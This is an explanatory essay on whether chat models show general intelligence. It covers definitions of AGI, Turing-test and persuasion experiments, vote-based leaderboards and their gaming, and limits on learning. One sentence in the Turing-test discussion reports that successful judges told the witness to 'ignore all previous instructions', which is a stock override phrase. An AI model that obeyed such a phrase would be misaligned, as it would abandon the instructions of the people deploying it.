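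The contribution of pairs is easier to estimate, at least for the fully open models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, DPO supplied somewhat more than half of the 4.0 points gained after SFT. In Instella-MoE it supplied about two-thirds of a 1.6-point gain, although that model's reinforcement learning had a narrow target. In competition mathematics, it supplied about 30% of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's gain of nearly 50 points. These shares cover only the gains after SFT, and much of a model's ability comes from the base model and SFT. *DeepSeek-V4* also shows that a developer can build a strong model without a DPO stage. Preference pairs are therefore a useful and fairly cheap way to improve a capable model, but other methods can at least partly replace them.

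## What general intelligence is taken to mean

Whether a chat model's abilities amount to general intelligence depends partly on the definition, and the definitions in use call for different measurements. Psychologists already had a definition, based on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor behind these results g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about machines has mostly ignored this work.

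That debate is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Computer scientists took up the term in the early 2000s. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

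### Five definitions

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who equate intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π acts in an environment μ and collects rewards, which can never add up to more than 1. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. The sum covers every environment whose behavior a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

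Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 20 bits. A simple learner that earns a reward of 0.8 in the first, 0.6 in the second and nothing in the third scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.275. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.000001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards.

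Nobody can compute K exactly, which makes a practical test hard to build, as Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The formula ranks agents but does not set a score at which an agent counts as generally intelligent.

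The AI researcher François Chollet objects to any absolute scale of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from a theorem that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. A measure therefore needs a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people. Human ability is also specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they are worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route.

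Within the chosen range, Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He doesn't count the skills themselves, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The measure also takes into account how far the test departs from the practice:

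generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that solves the test, and T is the shortest program that does best during practice. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from T. If describing S takes 1,000 bits but producing it from T takes only 200, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If T already solves the test, the difficulty is zero, and passing the test doesn't show an ability to generalize.

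*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by their results, regardless of how they achieve them. Its performance scale runs from level 0, which is no AI, to level 5, which is better than every human. Level 1 means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. The paper also separates narrow systems from general ones, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the one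 it reaches on most tasks. Level 2, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks, and their split between narrow and general is crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who divide generality into five levels by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, return to psychology. For them, AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human cognition and give each a weight of 10%:

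| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The equal weights are a choice, and a high total score can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% but could not store memories would still have a kind of amnesia.

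Economic definitions are based on the work a system does rather than its abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some tasks requiring intelligence have no clear economic value, and that law or custom may prevent a capable system from being deployed.

A more demanding definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for that, but 2116 for a 50% chance of full automation of labor. The two outcomes sound almost the same but the dates are 69 years apart, so forecasts of this kind depend heavily on wording.

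### Six cases

| Case | Success across environments | Efficient learning | Levels | Profile of abilities | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Very low | None | Narrow, level 0 | About 1% | No |
| Chess program | Very low | None once finished | Narrow, level 4 or 5 | About 0% | No |
| Chat model without tools | Unmeasured, probably above the chess program | Disputed | General, level 1 in 2023 | 57% for GPT-5 | No |
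| Current agent with tools | Unmeasured | Disputed | General, level 1 or higher | Depends on memory | Unproven |
| Average person | Unmeasured | The standard of comparison | Level 2 at everyday tasks | Below 100% | No |
| Expert | Close to the average person | Close to the average person | Level 3 or 4 in one field | Below 100% | No |

Some of these ratings come from the works themselves, and the rest follow from their wording. Nobody calls the calculator or the chess program generally intelligent. The calculator might earn a point from Hendrycks and colleagues for fast sums, but it can't read the word problems in their arithmetic test. The original table by Morris and colleagues, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, lists both Deep Blue and the newer program Stockfish as narrow systems, at levels 4 and 5. For Chollet, a finished chess program is a product of intelligence, and the intelligence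 belongs to whatever made the program, such as a training procedure that could also learn other games.

These definitions lead to different judgments of chat models. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" in September 2023, since they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other tasks at a lower level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the same rating to systems from about 2024. Chat models are harder to judge by Chollet's standard. Their parameters stay fixed while they are in use, which suggests a fixed set of skills, but they can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, which is a form of learning.

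An agent is a chat model that can also run programs, search the web and work through many steps. Morris and colleagues judge it only by its results, whatever tools it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and call some aids "capability contortions", such as rereading long transcripts instead of remembering them, or searching instead of recalling reliably. Better tools could therefore raise an agent's level on the Morris scale without improving its profile on the Hendrycks one. Neither group's published ratings cover the agents of late 2026.

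The two human cases show how demanding some of the definitions are. No individual meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, since even an excellent surgeon can't outperform other people at most kinds of paid work. A score of 100% in the profile requires mastery of all ten abilities, which is more than a college degree implies. An average person would score lower, but how much lower is a guess, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing tests for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. Two of the definitions also give little credit for expertise, since Legg and Hutter's formula gives complex specialties almost no weight and Chollet regards expertise as skill already acquired.

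### The claim that it has arrived

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarize the argument, generality is what matters, and the models were general because they could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many tasks, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn from examples in a prompt. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth isn't enough when a model can attempt mathematics or code but often gets it wrong.

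A newer version of the argument relies on the improvement in performance since then. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen, Belkin and colleagues conclude that the leading models meet the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because few people meet it.

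The strongest part of this case is its argument for applying the same standard to machines and people. We judge other people intelligent by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and we still consider them intelligent when they make mistakes or know nothing about chemistry. People are supposed to be examples of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them is strange. On this view, critics who require machines to think like people or succeed at every task are holding them to a higher standard than they hold people.

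But ordinary people can retain what they learn from one day to the next, which the models of 2025 could not. A new employee remembers on Tuesday what a colleague explained on Monday, while GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for storing memories. Someone who considers these models generally intelligent could answer that people with severe amnesia can still reason and converse, and few would say that they aren't intelligent. That is a good answer if the question is about reasoning, but a weaker one if general intelligence includes being able to learn a job.

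Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued the opposite two months before the *Nature* comment, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*. He accepts that AGI is possible but doubts that language models will lead to it. He finds the same faults in every generation of models, including invented facts, unreliable reasoning and errors that are hard to predict, and considers them inherent in the technology. His definition of AGI requires reliability comparable to a human's, so breadth can't compensate for these faults. He also recalls his daughter, at three, working out a new way to climb off a chair without trial and error and without having seen anyone do it.

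The evidence partly contradicts Marcus, and some of it comes from a paper he co-wrote with Hendrycks. In it, GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and seven out of ten for reasoning about new problems, but no points for avoiding invented facts. His complaint about reliability therefore had more support in 2025 than his complaint about reasoning. These scores don't show how later models behave, but if the faults are inherent, they should keep appearing.

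Other replies question the terms of the debate. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing, and argues that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal.

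### Disagreement about the word and about the facts

If two people agree about everything an agent did but disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, they disagree about what the term means. Aguilera Briones cites the dispute over a 2023 Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, in which people largely agreed about what the model had done but not about whether it counted. Chen and colleagues seem to differ from Hendrycks and colleagues partly in this way, because both groups could accept that a model forgets yesterday's conversation and still disagree about whether that matters.

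Aguilera Briones also tested how much the definition matters, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The definitions based on levels, a profile of abilities and efficient learning did not support it, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement.

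Aguilera Briones expects the dispute to continue even with better evidence, because calling something intelligent evaluates it as well as describing it. That seems likely while models are strong in some areas and weak in others. If a system met every definition, the choice of word would matter much less.

Other disagreements are about facts. Marcus's claim that the faults are inherent is a prediction, and so is the belief that more training will remove them. Another factual question is whether a model that passes an exam has the ability it tests or has practiced on similar questions. To check, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or replacing them with new ones of the same kind. If the best models then scored much lower, Chen and colleagues would lose much of their evidence for the second tier.

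Different findings should persuade different critics. By Chollet's standard, a system would have to learn unfamiliar tasks with about as little practice as people need, so results on ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark he designed to test this, should count for more than exam scores. Hendrycks and colleagues would look for a model that retains what it learns for weeks without rereading a record of it. A score above the median skilled adult's on most of an agreed list of tasks would settle the question for Morris and colleagues. Gopnik objects to the concept of general intelligence itself, so no test result could change her mind.

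Marcus named five tests in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Success at these would count against his view of the models, but his broader prediction is harder to refute. A model that succeeded without tools such as calculators and code interpreters would clearly prove him wrong. However, he treats the use of such tools as a sign that language models are only part of the solution, so he could still claim to be right if a successful agent relied on them.

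### Who moved the goalposts

Critics of the skeptics say, with some truth, that skeptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Legg and Hutter note that memory and arithmetic once seemed hallmarks of intelligence and that even chess yielded to brute-force search. Morris and colleagues dismiss the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, partly because language models already pass some versions of it. In WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), the evidence against GPT-4 included its failure to list ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Hendrycks and colleagues later found that GPT-5 had overcome GPT-4's difficulty with letters inside words, so skeptics can no longer rely on that kind of failure.

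Dropping a test can still be reasonable. People expected a machine that played chess well to be intelligent in other ways too. When Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else, they learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. The charge is fairer when a skeptic adds a new requirement only after the old one has been met. But the requirement that a system be able to learn predates ChatGPT. Gubrud included acquiring knowledge in his 1997 definition, Murray Shanahan described AGI in 2015 as able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Chollet distinguished learning from skill in 2019.

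The opposite charge is that companies and their researchers have made the target easier. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Mitchell says that common definitions stopped including physical tasks once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then the tasks a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. However, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel were already describing AGI in terms of cognitive tasks in the early 2000s, long before companies sold chat models.

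Financial interest is a better reason to be suspicious of a definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The label "Emerging AGI" likewise comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells one of the models that received it, although they also said that no public system had reached "Competent AGI". Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard, though not false, if its author profits from the verdict, particularly when regulations or contracts depend on whether AGI has arrived.

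## Whether skill in conversation shows general intelligence

People who agree on a definition of general intelligence can still disagree about whether skill in conversation is evidence of it. The answer depends partly on what chat models do better than people. Researchers have directly compared chat models with people at passing for human and at changing someone's mind.

### Passing for a person

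In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. The machine passes if judges can't do so reliably. Turing also predicted that by about 2000, judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was not his standard for passing.

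For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as the judge and as the person the judge had to identify. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes. Some chat models were told little more than to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges mistook each program for the person across 1,023 games.

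| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges pick the model as the human 50% of the time, they do no better than guessing. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that in both groups, so it matched their idea of a person better than the real participants did.

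Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen also ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 online participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, with GPT-5. They report that three systems in all reached at least 50%. GPT-4o and ELIZA fell far short, so the third must be GPT-5. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed in Finnish, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. But 36 games are too few to rule out a real, moderate ability to tell the model from a person.

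### Changing someone's mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Other participants had an unrelated chat as a baseline.

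The models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than random online workers did, 5.6 points more than the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each. Forty-three of them then practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their own conversations, but they still trailed by 4.1 points in the rematch.

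That gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length. The coached debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

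This skill is therefore superhuman only in the volume of material the AI produces, at a speed no person can type. At a human pace, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The AI's advantage also extended to donations. When people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But the effects on opinion faded. Five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points from talking to AI had shrunk to 1.9, and a shift of 7.3 points from talking to people had shrunk to 0.4. All the conversations were by text and between strangers, so the study doesn't cover face-to-face sales or a friend's advice.

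### Ratings built from users' votes

Arena users compare answers from two models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. Because Arena has no human contestants, its ratings can show only that users like a model's answers better than other models', not that the model is better than a person.

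The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, as a reward model's scores do, but each rating applies to a whole chat model rather than a single answer. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to 64% of the votes, and a 20-point lead to 53%.

Leaderboards also share the weaknesses of reward models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After controlling for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% better odds of winning, which means 54% of the votes in an otherwise even match. The advantage in odds fell to 11% when they also controlled for length and vocabulary. Longer answers and more varied wording were also associated with winning.

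Adjusting for length and formatting can reorder a ranking. On the live French site in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena has shown adjusted ratings by default since May 2025. It isn't clear that adjusting makes a ranking more accurate, since good structure can be part of a good answer. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, the adjusted ranking agreed no better with independent benchmarks than the raw one.

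Developers can also select for a high rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good, because every measured rating includes some luck. If luck alone gives ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

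The top of the ranking can be even more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the models' order there.

### From good conversation to broad competence

The argument from conversation to general intelligence can be set out in four steps:

1. In conversation, a judge can bring up any subject.
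2. Only a system with broad competence can keep answering well, whatever the judge brings up.
3. Chat models keep answering well.
4. So chat models have broad competence.

Turing had the same reason for choosing conversation, which he thought could reach "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". But judges may not ask about such a wide range of subjects. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mainly cited the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. The judges who did best typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. On the French site, 89% of the votes came after a single question.

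Better questioning would probably make the test harder. The students asked more logic and math questions than the online participants and were better at spotting the programs, although they also did better with nearly every other kind of question. Verdicts also tended to be more accurate in longer games with Llama. No model in these experiments faced a trained examiner for several hours, which would be a much better test of whether a model can answer well on any subject.

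The effect of the persona is a more serious problem for the argument. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a slangy introvert doesn't change its knowledge of chemistry or law, yet its success rate rose from 36% to 73%. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, which has no knowledge of either subject. Success on the test evidently depends on much besides competence. Knowledge can even count against a system, since judges were often right when they picked as human the witness who didn't know something that any AI should know. A very knowledgeable system has to hide its knowledge to pass, so whether a system passes is poor evidence of its competence.

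### Block's machine and the size of a conversation

Even perfect questioning might not establish that a system is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on the replies themselves.

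The usual answer is that nobody could build Block's table. If a judge has ten sensible choices for each word, a hundred words of questions can take 10^100 forms, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) develops this reply, arguing that a machine of any physically possible size must generate some of its answers because it can't store them all. The largest Llama model in Jones and Bergen's experiment has 405 billion parameters, far too few to hold the table.

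This reply doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that his machine be conceivable. If it is, intelligence can't just be the ability to converse well. But conversing well can still be good evidence of intelligence in a world where no such machine can exist, and the four-step argument requires only evidence.

However, many systems lie somewhere between a complete table and broad competence. ELIZA uses a few rules, rather than a table of conversations, mostly to turn the user's words back into questions. Judges still preferred it to a real person in 23% of games. A chat model might likewise combine remembered passages with patterns that work for common questions and fail on unusual ones. Such shortcuts are less likely to work when the questioning is longer and stranger.

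The second step also seems plausible partly because of our experience with people. Someone who talks well about tax law can usually do tax work, because people seldom learn one without the other. A model that learned from text may not combine skills in the same way. *RogueAI* (2026) makes a similar point about the Turing test, which relied on fluent, fitting text being a rare sign of thought, though such text is no longer rare.

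### The calculator comparison

In an early letter called *AGI Progress Report*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the superhuman abilities of language models to a calculator's arithmetic, which nobody takes as a sign that the calculator can do anything else. Ng also recalled IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the Go program AlphaGo. Some people thought both were stronger forms of AI than they were.

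The comparison fits the persuasion results well, because the AI's lead over the debaters came from speed and volume, which are also a calculator's advantages. That lead is weak evidence of other abilities. The comparison fits poorly with the breadth of conversation, since one chat model can discuss chess, tax and a friend's illness, while a chess program can't attempt a question about tax. Watson is a more worrying precedent, because quiz questions also cover many subjects, and its wins still misled people about what it could do.

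Marcus adds that ChatGPT is less reliable than a calculator. A model can thus cover far more subjects than a calculator and still be less dependable on any one question. The range of subjects it can discuss doesn't show how often its answers are right, which can only be learned by checking them.

### Whether votes go with other abilities

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether models that win votes also do well on tests that don't depend on anyone's preferences. They compared the French ranking, before any adjustment for style, with seven other measures. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

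| Independent measure | Models in common | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.75 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.72 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 |

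The French ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with Arena's, which also comes from votes, and only a slightly lower one with the science test. Votes therefore do carry information about a model's knowledge and mathematics. The link with programming looks weaker, but with 10 or 12 models these figures are very uncertain. There are also large exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash ranking fifth on the live French site and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th, although the Pro model scores 155 on the Epoch index and the Flash model 140.

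The comparison includes no long tasks. The closest candidate was SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, but Zilinskas and colleagues left it out because only nine models appeared in both rankings. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how models perform in sustained work with real consequences. The correlations with science and mathematics suggest that votes measure more than persuasiveness. The French data provide no evidence for or against the claim about sustained work.

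A correlation across models also doesn't show that training for one ability improves the other. Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. In some of the experiments described earlier, chat scores rose while mathematics scores fell, or the reverse.

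The same chat rating can be stronger or weaker evidence of broad ability, depending on how the model was trained. If the developer trained it on users' votes, or with reward models that imitate those votes, the rating may reflect little beyond that training. A high rating is better evidence when it is a by-product of other training, but outsiders usually can't tell which kind of training produced it.

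### A common factor across benchmarks

Defenders of the argument can point out that scores on quite different tests rise together. Among people, the common factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Among language models, the common factor often accounts for more. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac put the share at 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90%, though across only 19 models and five benchmarks.

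These figures mean that a model that beats others on one test will probably beat them on the rest. They don't show that a single ability is responsible, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose one older model scores 30 in mathematics and 40 in coding, and another scores 40 in mathematics and 30 in coding. Two newer models each score 50 points higher than one of these on both tests. The correlation across all four models is 0.92, yet within each generation the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also warns that models share much of their training text and that developers try to raise scores on known benchmarks, either of which could make scores rise together.

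The tests may also be too similar. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence partly because they would expect true general intelligence to show in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. Some analyses also find that a single factor doesn't fully explain the scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor that left some correlations between tests unexplained. For example, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do worse on TruthfulQA than the general factor predicted.

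A common factor describes how models differ, not how good any of them is. If every model failed completely at some ability, their scores on it would be identical, and the ability would not affect the factor, however important it was. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code, and none of them tests conversation or work that lasts for days.

The factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that, on four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. If that is right, skill in one area now predicts skill in others less well. But the later figure comes from only four models, so the change could be due to which models happened to have complete scores.

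### General ability now and progress toward it

A model is general to the extent that it does well across many kinds of task today, and it progresses toward general intelligence if the abilities it lacks are improving. Success in conversation could be good evidence of one but poor evidence of the other.

Turing tests are a poor measure of further progress because models have little left to gain on them. Once judges can do no better than guess, a higher success rate shows only that a model better matches what judges expect of a person. Arena's ratings can keep rising indefinitely, but they are relative to other models, and no rating corresponds to human ability.

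Marcus thinks language models can improve a great deal without getting closer to general intelligence. He adapts an analogy from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in which a better ladder takes you higher but doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. The analogy is persuasive only if language models can't gain the missing abilities, which has to be checked for each ability.

The profiles by Hendrycks and colleagues allow a rough check. Reasoning about new problems improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with the view that developing chat models brings no progress toward general intelligence, although the storing of long-term memories didn't improve at all. Reading and writing improved over the same period, but so did the methods for training on mathematics and code, so better conversation may have contributed nothing to the better reasoning. Showing that conversational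 skill itself leads toward general intelligence would require improving only a model's conversation and finding that its other abilities improved too. Lanchantin and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained a model with online DPO on chat alone, and the model got worse at mathematics.

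## Explanations from weak learning of new things

Two explanations of why chat models might fall short of general intelligence rest on differences between how people and machines learn. For example, a person who spends a month practicing conversation doesn't usually get worse at algebra, but a model trained on conversation might. The first explanation is that models learn too inefficiently, so they have many fixed skills but little ability to gain new ones. The second is that they keep nothing from experience after their developers release them.

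### One correction on Monday

Suppose that on Monday a manager tells a new employee and a chat model that one customer counts its orders in pallets, not boxes. Both get the day's remaining orders right. Each needed only one example, so on this point they are equal in sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

The model, however, learned only within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Its parameters have not changed since Sunday, so in a new conversation on Tuesday it counts boxes again, while the employee counts pallets. The employee has shown continual learning, in which experience lastingly changes the learner without erasing what it already knew.

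Software can save a note about the pallets and insert it into Tuesday's conversation, and the model will then get Tuesday's orders right too. But the note covers only one customer, whereas by the end of the month the employee may also have noticed that others in the same trade count in pallets, and may have started asking about units before taking an order.

### Two arguments

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, is the best-known source of the first explanation. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives it in a strong form. The essay's earlier title was "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", and its argument has three premises:

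1. General intelligence requires learning unfamiliar things quickly from little experience.
2. Current models need vast amounts of data for each skill and can do little beyond what the data cover.
3. More data and computation add skills but don't make the learning much more efficient.

If all three premises are true, larger models of the same kind won't become generally intelligent. For the second premise, Bouchard points to AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. For the third premise, Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up the reinforcement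 learning of language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.

A rough calculation for language gives an even larger ratio. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20, or nearly 300 million tokens. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens uses about 50,000 times as many, although the model also learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages.

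The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, have both stressed the second explanation. Patel set it out in a 2025 essay, and Karpathy included the lack of continual learning among the reasons he gave Patel that year for thinking general intelligence was about a decade away. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People become useful in a job largely by learning from corrections, failures and details of the workplace.
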